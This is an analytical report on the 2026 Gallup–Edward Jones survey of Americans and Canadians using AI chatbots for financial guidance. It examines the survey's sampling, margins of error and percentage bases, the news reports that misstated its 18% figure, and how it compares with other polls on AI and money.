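# The 2026 Gallup–Edward Jones survey on Americans' use of AI for financial advice

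## What the survey asked and what it found

Gallup conducted a survey for the brokerage firm Edward Jones and found that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance in the year before spring 2026 used AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Gallup also asked how much confidence people had in various sources' expertise in managing money. About 3 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in AI, including 3% who had a great deal, while 79% had at least some confidence in human financial advisers. Kemp reported these results for Gallup in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* in August 2026.

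AI assistants, also called chatbots, are general-purpose products that people ask questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce answers. A robo-adviser is an older type of tool, an automated service that builds and manages an investment portfolio by set rules. A financial adviser is a human professional who is paid to advise on money. Gallup listed AI assistants, robo-advisers and financial advisers separately, so people whose savings are with a robo-adviser should not be among the 18% unless they also asked something like ChatGPT a money question.

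### Sponsor, samples and dates

Edward Jones, the survey's sponsor, has a stake in the subject because it sells the kind of guidance that ranked highest for confidence. The firm reported more than 20,000 financial advisers, over 9 million clients and $2.4 trillion in client assets in its June 2 press release, *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026). Gallup conducted the interviews and described its method, and there is no sign that the sponsorship affected the percentages. It more likely influenced which questions the survey included and which answers made the headlines.

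AI was a side topic in the survey, which mainly measured what the two organizations call financial fulfillment, a 37-item score for how far a person's finances support the life they want. The first release, Gallup's *Fewer Than One in Five Financially Fulfilled in U.S., Canada*, came out in June and dealt almost entirely with that score. It included the figures for internet research and financial advisers, but Gallup didn't publish the AI figures until August. By then the answers were four months old, a fairly long time for products that change this fast.

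For the US part, Gallup interviewed 5,075 adults over the web between March 20 and April 6, 2026. They belonged to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection from the population (a "probability-based" panel). Gallup's full US report, *Money and Meaning* (2026), contains the rest of the method. Gallup weighted the answers to match the country on age, gender, race, ethnicity, education and region. It puts the margin of sampling error, the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled, at ±1.8 percentage points for the full sample at the 95% level. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about ±1.4 points, and the difference presumably reflects the weighting. Margins for smaller groups are wider, but Gallup does not say how wide.

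The survey included only people aged 21 or older, so its "Gen Z" group covers ages 21 to 29 and leaves out the 18-to-20-year-olds whom many polls of adults include. Because it was a web survey, it also left out people who never go online, which if anything would slightly raise the figures for AI and internet research.

The Canadian sample is weaker. Gallup surveyed 2,117 adults aged 21 and over, in English or French, between March 25 and April 3. Its June article says they came from a "nonprobability online panel", which means that members signed up themselves and nobody knows what chance any given Canadian had of being selected. Yet the Canadian edition of Gallup's *Money and Meaning* (2026) calls the same sample "nationally representative" and gives a margin of error of ±2.2 points. Weighting can make an opt-in sample match the country on age or education, but a margin of error assumes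 random selection, which this sample lacked, so the ±2.2 figure is not very reliable.

### Where people went for guidance

About three-quarters of the US adults had sought financial guidance from at least one source in the past 12 months. These are the guidance-seekers, and they are the base (the group of people of whom Gallup takes the percentage) for all the figures on sources. Among them, these shares had used:

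- their own internet research: 73%
- family members: 35%
- professional financial advisers: 32%
- news, media or social media: 26%
- friends: 23%
- AI tools: 18%

People could name several sources, and the six figures add up to 207%. Many of the 18% who used AI presumably used other sources too, perhaps searching the web or asking a parent, but Kemp gives no figure for people who relied on AI alone. The totals therefore don't show how many people replaced another source with a chatbot.

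The survey also asked about sources besides these six. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, reports that about 2 in 10 turned to an author, speaker or influencer. Smaller shares relied on an employer or retirement plan provider, a robo-adviser, or a teacher or professor. Roughly as many people therefore used AI as turned to authors, speakers or influencers, and noticeably fewer than turned to friends.

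Gallup's headline figure for AI use is 18%. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) gave the same figure on August 6, but InvestmentNews' *Americans trust financial advisors most so why is there an engagement gap?* (2026), published the same day, put it at 19%. The one-point difference does not affect the rest of this report.

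AI use was also somewhat more common among financially stressed people. Of the people who sought guidance, 21% of those Gallup classed as financially stressed on its 37-item score had used AI, compared with 15% of those it classed as financially fulfilled.

Nearly 7 in 10 Canadians had looked for guidance, a smaller share than in the United States. Those who had were less likely than Americans to have done their own internet research (59%) and more likely to have gone to a financial adviser (43%) or to family (40%). InvestmentNews reports that 21% of all Canadian adults had used AI, but this figure is very probably a share of guidance-seekers. The article also describes the American figure of 18% as a share of all adults, and that one is certainly a share of guidance-seekers.

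The 11-point gap between Americans and Canadians in the use of advisers is large enough to take seriously, even though the Canadian sample came from an opt-in panel, but the 3-point gap in AI use is not. People who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with digital tools, which would inflate the Canadian AI figure. But the same Canadians reported much less internet research than the Americans did, so any bias does not simply inflate every online activity.

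### Confidence in AI and in other sources

Gallup asked everyone the confidence question, including the quarter of US adults who had sought no guidance. The figure usually reported is the share with at least some confidence, which combines those who answered "a great deal" and those who answered "some".

Financial advisers ranked highest for confidence at 79%, with roughly a quarter of adults having a great deal of confidence in them. Finance professors followed at 64% and family members at 62%, according to PLANADVISER's *Younger Adults Favor Self-Directed Financial Guidance Over Advisers, per Edward Jones*. Friends or colleagues were at 54%. AI ranked far lower, and social media influencers ranked below AI.

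Gallup's text does not give the share of Americans confident in AI to the nearest percentage point. Kemp writes of "no more than three in 10", and both PLANADVISER and Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* put it below 30%, so the true value is probably in the high twenties. The 3% with a great deal of confidence is given to the nearest point. Confidence in AI is lukewarm, since only about one in ten of the people with any real confidence in it chose the top answer, compared with nearly one in three for financial advisers.

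Canadians answered similarly. Seventy-six percent had at least some confidence in financial advisers, while again no more than 3 in 10 had at least some confidence in AI, including 4% who had a great deal.

The question was only about expertise, so the answers don't measure people's willingness to use AI for financial advice. Someone might think an AI assistant knows a lot about pensions but not want to tell it their salary, or might doubt its expertise but use it because it is free and available at any hour. Similarly, nearly two-thirds of adults trust the expertise of finance professors, though very few have one they can ask.

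The sponsor's interpretation of the results goes beyond the published figures. David Chubak, the head of wealth management at Edward Jones, told Fox Business that "people aren't ready to trust AI as the decision maker for them". That may well be true, but a low rating for AI's expertise doesn't show that people are unwilling to let it decide, and Gallup has reported no question about who or what makes the decision.

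### Differences between generations

These answers vary more by age than by nationality. The table combines figures from Kemp, Morga and PLANADVISER, with age bands from the full US report. The two columns on use are percentages of each generation's guidance-seekers, and the last column is a percentage of all adults in that generation.

| Generation (age in 2026) | Used AI | Used a financial adviser | At least some confidence in AI |
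|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (21–29) | 26% | 14% | 32% |
| Millennials (30–46) | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| Gen X (47–61) | 16% | 34% | 27% |
| Baby boomers (62–80) | 7% | 55% | 15% |

Among the youngest people who sought financial guidance, nearly twice as many consulted AI as consulted a financial adviser. AI was also slightly ahead among millennials. In Gen X, more people consulted an adviser than AI, and among baby boomers almost eight times as many did.

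Confidence in AI also falls with age, but less steeply. Nearly two-thirds of millennials, the most confident generation, did not express even "some" confidence. Their 4-point lead over Gen Z could easily be chance, because each generation is only part of the sample and has a wider margin of error than the ±1.8 points for the whole. The gap between either generation and the boomers is less likely to be chance.

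The age pattern is specific to AI and advisers. Use of internet research varied little across the three younger generations, at 75% for Gen Z, 79% for millennials and 76% for Gen X. Among Gen Z respondents, 22% used authors, speakers and influencers, not far below the share who used AI, even though adults as a whole rated influencers' expertise very low.

Cost is one likely reason younger people use advisers less. Morga points out that a chatbot, a web search or a call to a relative costs little or nothing, while hiring a professional is a bigger commitment. Older people also tend to have more savings to take advice about. A single survey cannot separate these explanations or show whether today's 25-year-olds will move to advisers as they age or keep using AI.

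The pattern by age was the same in Canada. About 30% of Gen Z and millennials who sought guidance there had used AI, compared with much smaller shares of older people, and 65% of boomers had used a financial adviser. The share who looked for guidance at all fell more with age in Canada, from 83% of Gen Z to 58% of boomers, than in the United States, where it fell from 81% to 70%.

### The wording of the questions

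Gallup's full reports on the two countries only paraphrase the questions about sources of guidance and confidence in those sources. The US report does print the exact wording of other items, such as "Do you have any of the following?", which introduces a list of savings and plans.

The paraphrases of the survey question differ slightly. In its June article, Gallup wrote that people had "relied on" their own internet research in the past 12 months. In August, Kemp wrote that people had "sought financial guidance from" AI tools, and elsewhere that they had "used" them. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what an index fund is has used AI for a money question, but it is less clear that they sought financial guidance, and even less clear that they relied on AI. If respondents saw the stricter wording, the 18% leaves out a good deal of casual use.

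Search engines also make the categories harder to separate, because many now put an AI-written answer above the list of links. A person who searched for mortgage rates and read only that answer could reasonably have ticked "internet research", "AI" or both. Since 73% reported internet research and 18% reported AI, even a modest number of people classifying such searches differently would noticeably change the AI figure.

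In April 2025 Gallup asked 2,036 members of the same panel whether they used each of ten sources of financial advice, and 41% of all adults said they used financial advisers or planners. A year later the figure was 32%, but only of people who had sought guidance, so the drop among all adults was even larger. The 12-month limit, the different list of sources and the different age range probably explain most of it, since it is unlikely that so many Americans left their advisers within a year. AI was not among the ten sources in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 18%, and Gallup's data cannot show how fast the use of AI for financial guidance has grown.

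Morga quotes the top two answers to the confidence question as "a great deal" and "some". Gallup's account leaves out the lower options and whether people could answer that they didn't know. Fortune's headline that "another 70% don't trust it" implies that everyone outside the top two answers is a skeptic. Some of them surely are, but others may never have tried an AI assistant and have no view of its expertise. Respondents with no view who have to pick an answer will often pick a low one.

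The published results also don't cover what people asked AI about, so the 18% figure doesn't separate people who wanted a definition from people who asked where to put their life savings. Chubak told Fox Business that the questions tend to be "tactical" ones, about 401(k) retirement plans or 529 education savings accounts, and that people take their deeper worries to an adviser. His observation may be based on the firm's clients, but it is not a Gallup finding.

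## How to work out what the percentages mean

### From guidance-seekers to all adults

The 18% is a share of the people who sought financial guidance. Kemp reports that three-quarters of Americans did so, which means the share of all adults is 13.5% (0.18 × 0.75). About one in seven adults aged 21 and over therefore used AI for financial guidance in the year before the survey. Edward Jones puts the US population of that age at 260 million, so that is roughly 35 million people.

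"Three-quarters" could mean anything from 73% to 77%, but Kemp also gives the rate for each group on the fulfillment score. Guidance-seekers made up 77% of financially fulfilled adults, 75% of the middle group, which Gallup calls "conflicted", and 73% of the financially stressed. Those groups are 16%, 51% and 32% of all adults, so the weighted average is 74.7%, which is close enough to use 75%.

The same multiplication works for the other sources on Gallup's list:

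| Source | Share of guidance-seekers | Share of all adults (approx.) | People (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own internet research | 73% | 55% | 142 million |
| Family members | 35% | 26% | 68 million |
| Financial advisers | 32% | 24% | 62 million |
| News, media or social media | 26% | 20% | 51 million |
| Friends | 23% | 17% | 45 million |
| AI tools | 18% | 13.5% | 35 million |

Converting the percentages to shares of all adults doesn't change the order of the sources, but it can make a claim about "most" people false. In the US the claim is still true for internet research, which 55% of all adults did on their own. Gallup's Canadian report says "most Canadians" rely in part on their own internet research, citing 59%, but that is 59% of the roughly 68% who sought guidance, or about 40% of all Canadians.

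The share of people who sought guidance differs by generation, so each generation's AI figure has to be converted separately. Among Gen Z, 81% sought guidance and 26% of those used AI, or 21% of all Gen Z. Among baby boomers, 70% sought guidance and 7% of those used AI, or about 5% of all boomers. Kemp doesn't give the share of millennials who sought guidance, but if it is between 70% and 81%, 18% to 20% of all millennials used AI.

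### How news reports lost the base

Several news reports treated the 18% as a share of all Americans. Fortune's headline gave it as "20% of Americans", but the Associated Press story below it, by Morga, correctly gave the figure as about 1 in 5 of the people who had looked for financial advice. Whoever wrote the headline apparently converted "about 1 in 5" to a percentage and left out which people it referred to. Twenty percent of 260 million is 52 million people, about 50% more than the 35 million that the survey supports. The Winnipeg Free Press had run the same story a day earlier under the headline *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), which gives no percentage.

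InvestmentNews wrongly described the 18% as a share of US adults, which would be 47 million people. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) also used the wrong base and rounded the figure up to "about 20% of Americans". It reported that a quarter of respondents under 46 had used AI, but the share of everyone that age is closer to a fifth. Fox Business gave the right base in its text but the wrong one in a photo caption in the same article.

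Gallup's earlier publications made the mistake easy. In its June article, Gallup described financial advisers as "used by 32% in the U.S.", and in the full US report, it wrote that "most Americans" rely on internet research, with 73% in parentheses. The passage in the June article begins "When seeking guidance", which makes sense as a description of the base if you already know what the base is, but few people would have worked it out from those words alone.

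### Checking which base is right

Gallup published the same percentages in June and August with what look like different bases. Readers can test them against other figures from the survey. Edward Jones reports that 32% of people who had used a financial adviser in the past year were financially fulfilled, compared with 12% of people who had not. (The match with the 32% of guidance-seekers who used an adviser is a coincidence.) Among all adults, 16% were fulfilled.

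The overall 16% has to be an average of the 32% and the 12%, weighted by how many people fall in each group. If x is the share of all adults who used an adviser, then

32x + 12(1 − x) = 16

which gives 20x = 4, so x is 0.20. About 20% of all adults used an adviser.

If the August wording is right, and the 32% refers to guidance-seekers, x should be 24%. If the June wording is right, and it refers to all adults, x should be 32%. Neither is exactly 20%, but the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so each could be off by up to half a point. The values within that range that make x largest (31.5%, 11.5% and 16.5%) give 25%. Rounding can therefore just explain 24%, but not 32%. If 32% of all adults had used an adviser, more than 18% of adults would be fulfilled.

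The finding that 60% of fulfilled people had worked with an adviser provides another check. If it means 60% of all fulfilled adults, then 9.6% of the population is fulfilled and had an adviser (60% of 16%), and 6.4% is fulfilled and had none. Since 68% of adults had no adviser, their fulfillment rate would be about 9%, too far from the published 12% for rounding to explain. If it instead means 60% of fulfilled guidance-seekers, who are 77% of the fulfilled, the same steps give just over 11%, and rounding can explain the remaining gap.

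Both checks use the adviser figures because Gallup hasn't published the same figures for AI users. But AI was on the same list of sources, and Kemp states the base for all of them, so the 18% is almost certainly a share of guidance-seekers.

### Sampling error

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of sampling error around a percentage is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the percentage written as a decimal and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and that is the one pollsters normally quote. With 5,075 people it comes to ±1.4 points. Gallup reports ±1.8.

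Statisticians express the difference as a design effect, the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Here it is (1.8 ÷ 1.376)², or about 1.7, where 1.376 is the unrounded margin for a simple random sample. Dividing Gallup's 5,075 interviews by 1.7 gives roughly 3,000, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,000 people.

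Most of that loss probably comes from weighting. Gallup gives each panel member a starting weight based on their chance of selection, then usually adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the country on characteristics such as age and education (Gallup, 2022). People from groups that rarely answer surveys end up counting for more than one person each, so whatever is unusual about them also counts for more. For example, if 80 of 100 respondents counted once and 20 counted five times, the effective sample size would be the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, 180² ÷ 580, or about 56 people. The design effect would be about 1.8, close to Gallup's.

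The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, asks its members to discuss whether a reported margin of error allows for the design effect (*TI Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). Gallup's US report doesn't mention the design effect, but it is hard to see how Gallup got a margin of ±1.8 without allowing for it.

The margin for the 18% depends on the number of guidance-seekers, about 3,800 (75% of 5,075). Dividing that by 1.7 gives an effective sample of about 2,240, for which the formula gives a margin of ±1.6 points. Allowing for chance, AI use among guidance-seekers was probably between 16% and 20%. The margin for the 13.5% of all adults is about ±1.2 points, or a range of 32 to 38 million people. Even the top of that range is well below the 52 million implied by Fortune's headline.

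Percentages near zero have narrower margins of error. The 3% of adults with a great deal of confidence in AI has a margin of about ±0.6 points, so the share is still small after allowing for sampling error.

### The gap between stressed and fulfilled people

Gaps between groups are less certain than the overall figures, because each group is smaller than the full sample and has its own error. Kemp reports that 21% of financially stressed guidance-seekers used AI, compared with 15% of fulfilled ones.

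Gallup doesn't publish the number of respondents in each group, so readers have to estimate it. Stressed people are 32% of adults, and 73% of them sought guidance, which would be about 1,190 of the 5,075 respondents. Fulfilled people are 16% of adults, and 77% of them sought guidance, or about 625 respondents. With the same design effect of 1.7, the margins of error are ±3.0 points for the stressed group and ±3.6 for the fulfilled group.

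The margin of error for the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(3.0² + 3.6²), or about ±4.7 points. The 6-point gap could therefore be as small as about 1 point or as large as about 11. Kemp's description, "tilts somewhat toward the stressed", seems about right.

The estimated group sizes could be off by quite a lot. Gallup's percentages are weighted but the headcounts are not, and Gallup says that people under 30 and people with less education tend to leave its panel faster. Fulfilled people are mostly older and better off, so there may have been more than 625 of them and fewer than 1,190 stressed people. The design effect may also differ between the groups. Because of rounding, the published 21% and 15% could be as close as 20.5% and 15.4%, a gap of just over 5 points instead of 6.

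Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with financial stress. According to the full US report, 31% of baby boomers are fulfilled, compared with only 5% of Gen Z. Younger people use AI much more, so a group with more young people will show more AI use whatever their finances. Gallup would have to compare AI use among stressed and fulfilled people of the same age to separate the effect of financial stress from that of age, and it hasn't published that comparison.

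### What the margin leaves out

A margin of sampling error covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. Dominitz and Manski (2024), writing about election polls, argue that pollsters should report a "total margin of error" that includes every other source of error as well. They would base it on the mean square error, which adds the square of any systematic bias to the variance. Suppose confusion over what counts as using AI shifted Gallup's 18% by a hypothetical 3 points. The standard error from sampling is about 0.8 points, so the combined error would be √(0.8² + 3²), or about 3.1 points. Nearly all of that would come from the bias, so a larger sample would hardly reduce it.

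Question wording, including the overlap between "internet research" and "AI", is the most obvious candidate for such a bias.

Memory errors could also affect the 18%. Respondents had to think back 12 months, to the spring of 2025. Someone who asked a chatbot one question about a credit card in June 2025 may well have forgotten it, which would make the figure too low. People also tend to remember things as more recent than they were, which would make it too high. I don't see a good way to tell which effect is bigger. A 12-month question also counts someone who asked once the same as someone who asks every day, so the 18% can't be read as the share using AI for money questions in a given week.

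According to Gallup's 2022 document, about 10% of the people it tries to recruit typically join the panel, and about 40% of the members invited to a survey typically respond. So about 4% of the people Gallup originally tried to recruit answer a given survey. Weighting corrects for differences in age or education between those who answer and those who don't, but not for differences such as curiosity about new technology. Low response rates are normal in polling and don't mean the results are wrong, but they do mean that random selection guarantees less than the margin of error suggests.

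The survey leaves out 18-to-20-year-olds, of whom there are roughly 13 million in the US. If they used AI at the same rate as the rest of Gen Z, including them would raise the share of all adults who use it from 13.5% to just under 14%. They would have to be very different from people in their twenties to change the overall picture.

### The Canadian margin

The margin of ±2.2 points reported for Canada has no firm basis, because the Canadian panel is opt-in. Gallup explains in a methodology post that such panels "violate the statistical assumptions" behind ordinary standard errors and confidence intervals. In the same post, Gallup objects to organizations that describe an opt-in sample only as an "online, representative sample", because readers can't tell from this how the survey was done. The methods section of Gallup's own Canadian report doesn't mention opt-in recruitment.

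The Canadian margin of ±2.2 points is oddly small. A simple random sample of 2,117 people would have a margin of ±2.1 points, so ±2.2 implies a design effect of only about 1.1, compared with 1.7 in the US, even though Gallup weighted the answers in both countries. With the American design effect, the Canadian margin would be about ±2.8 points.

Pollsters can calculate a plus-or-minus figure for an opt-in sample, but Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains that the figure has to rest on modeling assumptions about what repeated samples would look like. AAPOR (2016) accepts such figures only if the pollster describes the model in detail and says how it checked the assumptions. The Canadian report labels its figure a margin of sampling error and contains no such description. At AAPOR's conference in May 2026, the pollster Langer (2026) quoted a blunter AAPOR statement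 that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample "is misleading".

Gallup also notes that opt-in respondents are more likely to answer "yes" and to choose positive answers on rating scales. This could have raised the Canadian figures for AI use and confidence in AI by an unknown amount. In any case, if 21% of Canadian guidance-seekers used AI, that is about 14% of all Canadian adults, almost the same share as in the US.

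### "Another 70% don't trust it"

The second half of Fortune's headline counts everyone without at least some confidence in AI as distrustful, though some of them may have had no opinion. The result also depends on how much confidence counts as trust. Fortune counted "some" confidence as trust, which gives 70% distrust. InvestmentNews counted only "a great deal", which gives 97% distrust, and so could write of AI users that "almost none of them trust the answer".

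InvestmentNews' rule would also mean that about three-quarters of Americans don't trust financial advisers, since only about a quarter have a great deal of confidence in them. Fortune's rule would make it 21%. The Associated Press story under Fortune's headline gives the adviser figure, about 8 in 10, but the headline doesn't, and the InvestmentNews article omits it. Without that comparison, the AI figure sounds more damning than it is, although Americans trust AI far less than advisers by either rule.

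The word "another" is also a problem, because it suggests that the 20% who use AI and the 70% who don't trust it are different people. The two figures come from separate questions, and Gallup hasn't published how the answers overlap. Cyber Daily's *AI financial advice still not trusted, despite use* (2026) assumes the opposite, reporting that "users still don't trust the results". The published figures don't support that either. About 13.5% of adults use AI and nearly 30% have at least some confidence in it, so every user could have had some confidence in it.

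## Why other surveys report much higher or lower use

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for money questions range from 7% to 66%. Gallup's figure, about 13.5% of all adults, is near the bottom. Most of the spread comes from what the pollsters asked and whom they counted.

The lowest recent figure is 7%, which Walster and Waters, in *The Early Adopters*, take from the survey behind the Financial Health Network's *Financial Health Pulse 2025 U.S. Trends Report* (2025). Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) reports 25%, and El Issa and Renter, in *Data*, report 26% from a poll for the personal finance site NerdWallet. J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025) reports 51%. TD Bank reported 10% in its *AI Insights Report* (2025) and 55% a year later (2026). The highest figure is in the Miami Herald's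 *The rise of fin-AI*, which the personal finance company Intuit Credit Karma wrote about its own survey.

| Survey | Result | Interviews | Time window | What counted as use | Base | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Health Network | 7% (3% in 2024) | Apr–May 2025 | Not stated | Using a generative AI chatbot for financial advice | All respondents | Probability-based, 7,425 households | Principal Foundation |
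| TD Bank | 10% | Mar 2025 | Current use | Using AI to manage personal finances | All adults | Ipsos online panel, 2,500 | A bank |
| J.D. Power | 51% | July 2025 | Past 3 months | Using an AI tool for "financial advice or information" | Probably AI users only | 4,000, recruitment not described | A market research firm |
| Credit Karma | 66% | Aug 2025 | Ever | Using generative AI to seek financial advice | People who had used generative AI | Online, 1,019, recruitment not described | A personal finance company |
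| TD Bank | 55% | Feb 2026 | Current use | Using AI to aid financial management decisions | All adults | Opt-in panel, 2,504 | A bank |
| Verasight | 25% | Mar 2026 | Ever | Any of several uses in managing finances or investing | All adults | Part random, part online recruitment, 1,000 | A polling company |
| NerdWallet | 26% | June 2026 | Ever | Using a chatbot to answer personal finance questions | All adults | Harris Poll, online, 2,003 | A site that earns money from financial advertisers |

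J.D. Power and Verasight print their survey questions next to the results. The wordings for the other surveys are the sponsors' paraphrases, which may be less precise than the questions respondents saw.

### Shares of AI users and shares of everyone

Credit Karma's 66% counts only people who had used generative AI. The company doesn't report what share of adults that is, but other surveys from the same months give an estimate. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) found that 55% of adults had used an AI tool in the previous three months, and J.D. Power found that 51% of consumers used such tools. Two-thirds of roughly half is about a third of all adults, so changing the base alone cuts Credit Karma's figure in half.

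J.D. Power's 51% very probably needs the same correction, although the firm describes it as a share of consumers. According to its slides, 90% use AI tools for shopping at least occasionally, and 72% use them for banking and financial services. Only 51% of consumers use AI tools at all, so J.D. Power must have asked these follow-up questions only of AI users. The question about financial advice comes straight after them. Among people under 40, 61% used AI tools and 62% had used one for financial advice or information, which makes little sense unless the 62% is a share of the 61%.

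If that is right, about 26% of all consumers had asked AI about money in the previous three months (0.51 × 0.51; the two percentages are the same by coincidence). Verasight and NerdWallet found about the same share, so the 51% no longer looks like an outlier.

### AI in a list of sources

J.D. Power surveyed another 4,000 consumers two months later and got a much lower figure. *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice* reports that 14% named AI tools or chatbots among the sources they typically consult, compared with 48% for friends and family, 26% for financial advisers and 21% for social media.

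Use probably did not fall by almost half over one summer. The July question was about AI alone, while September's included AI as one of several sources. September's question also used the word "typically", which excludes people who have only experimented. There were many of those in July, when 31% said they had tried AI for financial advice a couple of times. Another 20% had used it several times, equal to about 10% of all consumers, which is not far from September's 14%.

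With the base corrected, the figure fell by nearly half in both age groups, from about 38% to 21% for people under 40 and from about 19% to 10% for older people.

Credit Karma's survey has a similar gap. Sixty-six percent of generative AI users said they had sought financial advice from it, but only 41% listed finance among their uses for it, assuming both percentages have the same base. The survey also reports an 18% figure that is easy to confuse with Gallup's. It is the share of people looking for financial advice online who find generative AI the most useful source. Those people make up 51% of Americans, so the 18% amounts to about 9% of all adults.

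Gallup's AI figure also comes from a list of many sources. Credit One Bank (2026) asked specifically about AI in a survey published in April, the closest to Gallup's in date and time window. In that survey, 26% of consumers had sought financial advice from an AI app or chatbot in the past year, about twice Gallup's 13.5%. The higher figure is better for judging how many people have tried AI for financial advice, while the lower one is better for judging how many think of it as one of their sources of guidance.

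### What counts as use

Verasight's results show how far the definition alone can move a percentage, because the same 1,000 people answered for every item. It asked how they had used AI in managing their finances or investing, and let them tick several answers:

- researching financial topics: 14%
- researching investment options: 11%
- researching financial companies or providers: 9%
- making a decision about saving, budgeting or spending: 9%
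- making a specific investment: 5%
- choosing a financial company: 4%
- finding a financial professional: 4%

25% of adults ticked at least one answer (including "other"). A survey that asked only about researching financial topics would have reported 14%, and one that asked only about investments would have reported 5%. People seem to take such labels quite literally, since about 11% of adults had used AI for something on the list but hadn't ticked "financial topics", even though almost everything else on the list is arguably a financial topic.

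Question wording probably helps explain the gap between the Financial Health Network's 7% and J.D. Power's corrected 26%, which came from surveys only about two months apart. The Financial Health Network counted financial "advice" from a generative AI chatbot, while J.D. Power counted "advice or information" from any AI tool. Someone who asks what a credit score is has received information but might not call it advice. The samples also differed, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

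TD Bank's wording is broader still. Its press release refers to people who use AI to "aid their financial management decisions", and the full report, *Artificial Intelligence at the Consumer Inflection Point* (2026), refers to using AI to help manage their finances. Either phrase could include people who have never asked a chatbot anything but use a budgeting app that sorts purchases into categories or receive fraud alerts from their bank. Consumer Reports found that 60% of Americans believed they had encountered AI in dealings with a financial company, most often a customer service chatbot (46%), and only 7% had encountered it in investment advice. TD's 55% is quite believable under such a broad definition.

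TD's 55% figure is much less believable as the share of adults who ask chatbots for financial advice, yet American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* describes it that way, naming ChatGPT and Claude. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults ever used AI chatbots for any purpose, based on interviews with 5,119 members of Pew's probability-based panel in the same month as TD's survey. If Pew's figure is even roughly right, 55% of adults can't have been asking chatbots about money.

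Wording affects the figures for other sources of advice too. In April 2025, Gallup found that 36% of adults used "financial websites" for advice. A year later, about 55% had done their "own internet research". Some of that difference may reflect a real change in behavior, but the second phrase covers far more of what people do online.

### Past week, past year or ever

Whether a survey asks about the past year or about any use ever seems to make little difference. NerdWallet found that 26% of people had ever used a chatbot for money questions, and Credit One Bank's figure for the past year alone was also 26%. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and many people took up chatbots only recently, so few can have asked a money question more than a year ago and never again.

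NerdWallet also found that 49% of the AI users in its poll had asked AI a money question in the past week. That is about 13% of all adults, almost exactly the share that Gallup's figures imply for a whole year. NerdWallet ran its poll three months later, but that gap can't explain why as many people would report using AI in one week as in a year. Gallup's list probably missed many occasional users. Some of NerdWallet's respondents may also have exaggerated how recently they asked.

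### Panels and sponsors

These surveys don't show much higher AI use on opt-in panels, although such panels may attract people who are keen on new technology. J.D. Power, which doesn't describe its recruitment, found 51% of consumers using AI tools in July 2025, and Consumer Reports found 55% on a probability-based panel that autumn. When AI was one source in a list, J.D. Power's figure was 14%, close to Gallup's 13.5%.

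TD Bank's opt-in sample seems unusually keen on AI, with 78% using AI-enabled tools in their daily lives, compared with 49% using chatbots in Pew's survey the same month. At least part of that gap, too, comes from definitions, because "AI-enabled tools" covers more than chatbots. The best evidence for a panel effect is the Financial Health Network's 7%, which comes from a probability-based panel and is far below the other 2025 estimates, apart from TD's 10%. No survey asked both kinds of panel the same money question at the same time, so the effect of the panel can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

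There is little probability-based evidence on how many Americans use AI for financial advice. Pew asked about using chatbots for medical advice (20% of adults), news (13%) and emotional support (10%), but its published list of uses has no item on money. The Federal Reserve added questions on generative AI to its large annual survey of household finances in October 2025, but they were about the workplace, according to its *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*.

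Sponsors' interests don't predict the numbers very well either. Verasight sells polling, NerdWallet earns money from the financial companies that advertise on its site, and Credit One is a bank, yet their estimates are all 25% or 26%. Edward Jones, which sells human advice, sponsored a survey with one of the lowest figures. TD, which is developing AI banking services, sponsored the survey with the highest figure for all adults. But those two surveys also asked very different questions.

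The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the results it chooses to publicize. According to the full report on TD's 2025 survey, one in ten Americans used AI to manage their personal finances, but 61% of millennials already used AI tools to help with financial tasks. Millennials made up about 28% of TD's sample the following year. At that share, the millennial users alone would be about 17% of all adults, so the two figures must have measured different things. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents also agreed that AI had helped them improve their financial situation, about three times the share reported as using it to manage their finances.

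TD Bank's (2025) press release put the 61% under its headline and didn't mention the 10%. In 2026 the bank used the 10% as its baseline, so use appeared to have grown more than fivefold.

### AI answers in search results

Gallup's 18% probably excludes many people who read an AI summary in their search results and reported it only as internet research. Pew found that 60% of adults read such summaries, and another 10% weren't sure.

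By a rough estimate, counting people who read AI summaries could raise the share of adults using AI from 13.5% to nearly 40%. Among guidance-seekers, 73% did their own internet research and 18% used AI, so at least 55% did research without reporting AI use. If 60% of those people read an AI summary about money, they would make up 33% of guidance-seekers, or about 25% of all adults.

The 25-point estimate is probably too high, because Pew asked whether people ever read the summaries, not whether they read one about money. If only a third of those readers had read one on a financial search, they would add about 8 percentage points. Even then, the number of people who got money information from AI without reporting it would be well over half the number who reported using it.

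Chatbot users who see the tool as a better search engine might reasonably tick only "internet research" in a survey. In Oliver Wyman's *How Consumers Use AI To Achieve Financial Goals*, respondents most often named quick research through Google or another search engine as what AI had replaced.

Whether reading an AI summary in search results should count as using AI for guidance depends on the purpose. It probably shouldn't count in a study of whom people choose to trust, since the reader only ran a search. But it should if the concern is wrong answers, because a mistaken pension rule does the same harm wherever it appears.

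### Age and financial stress

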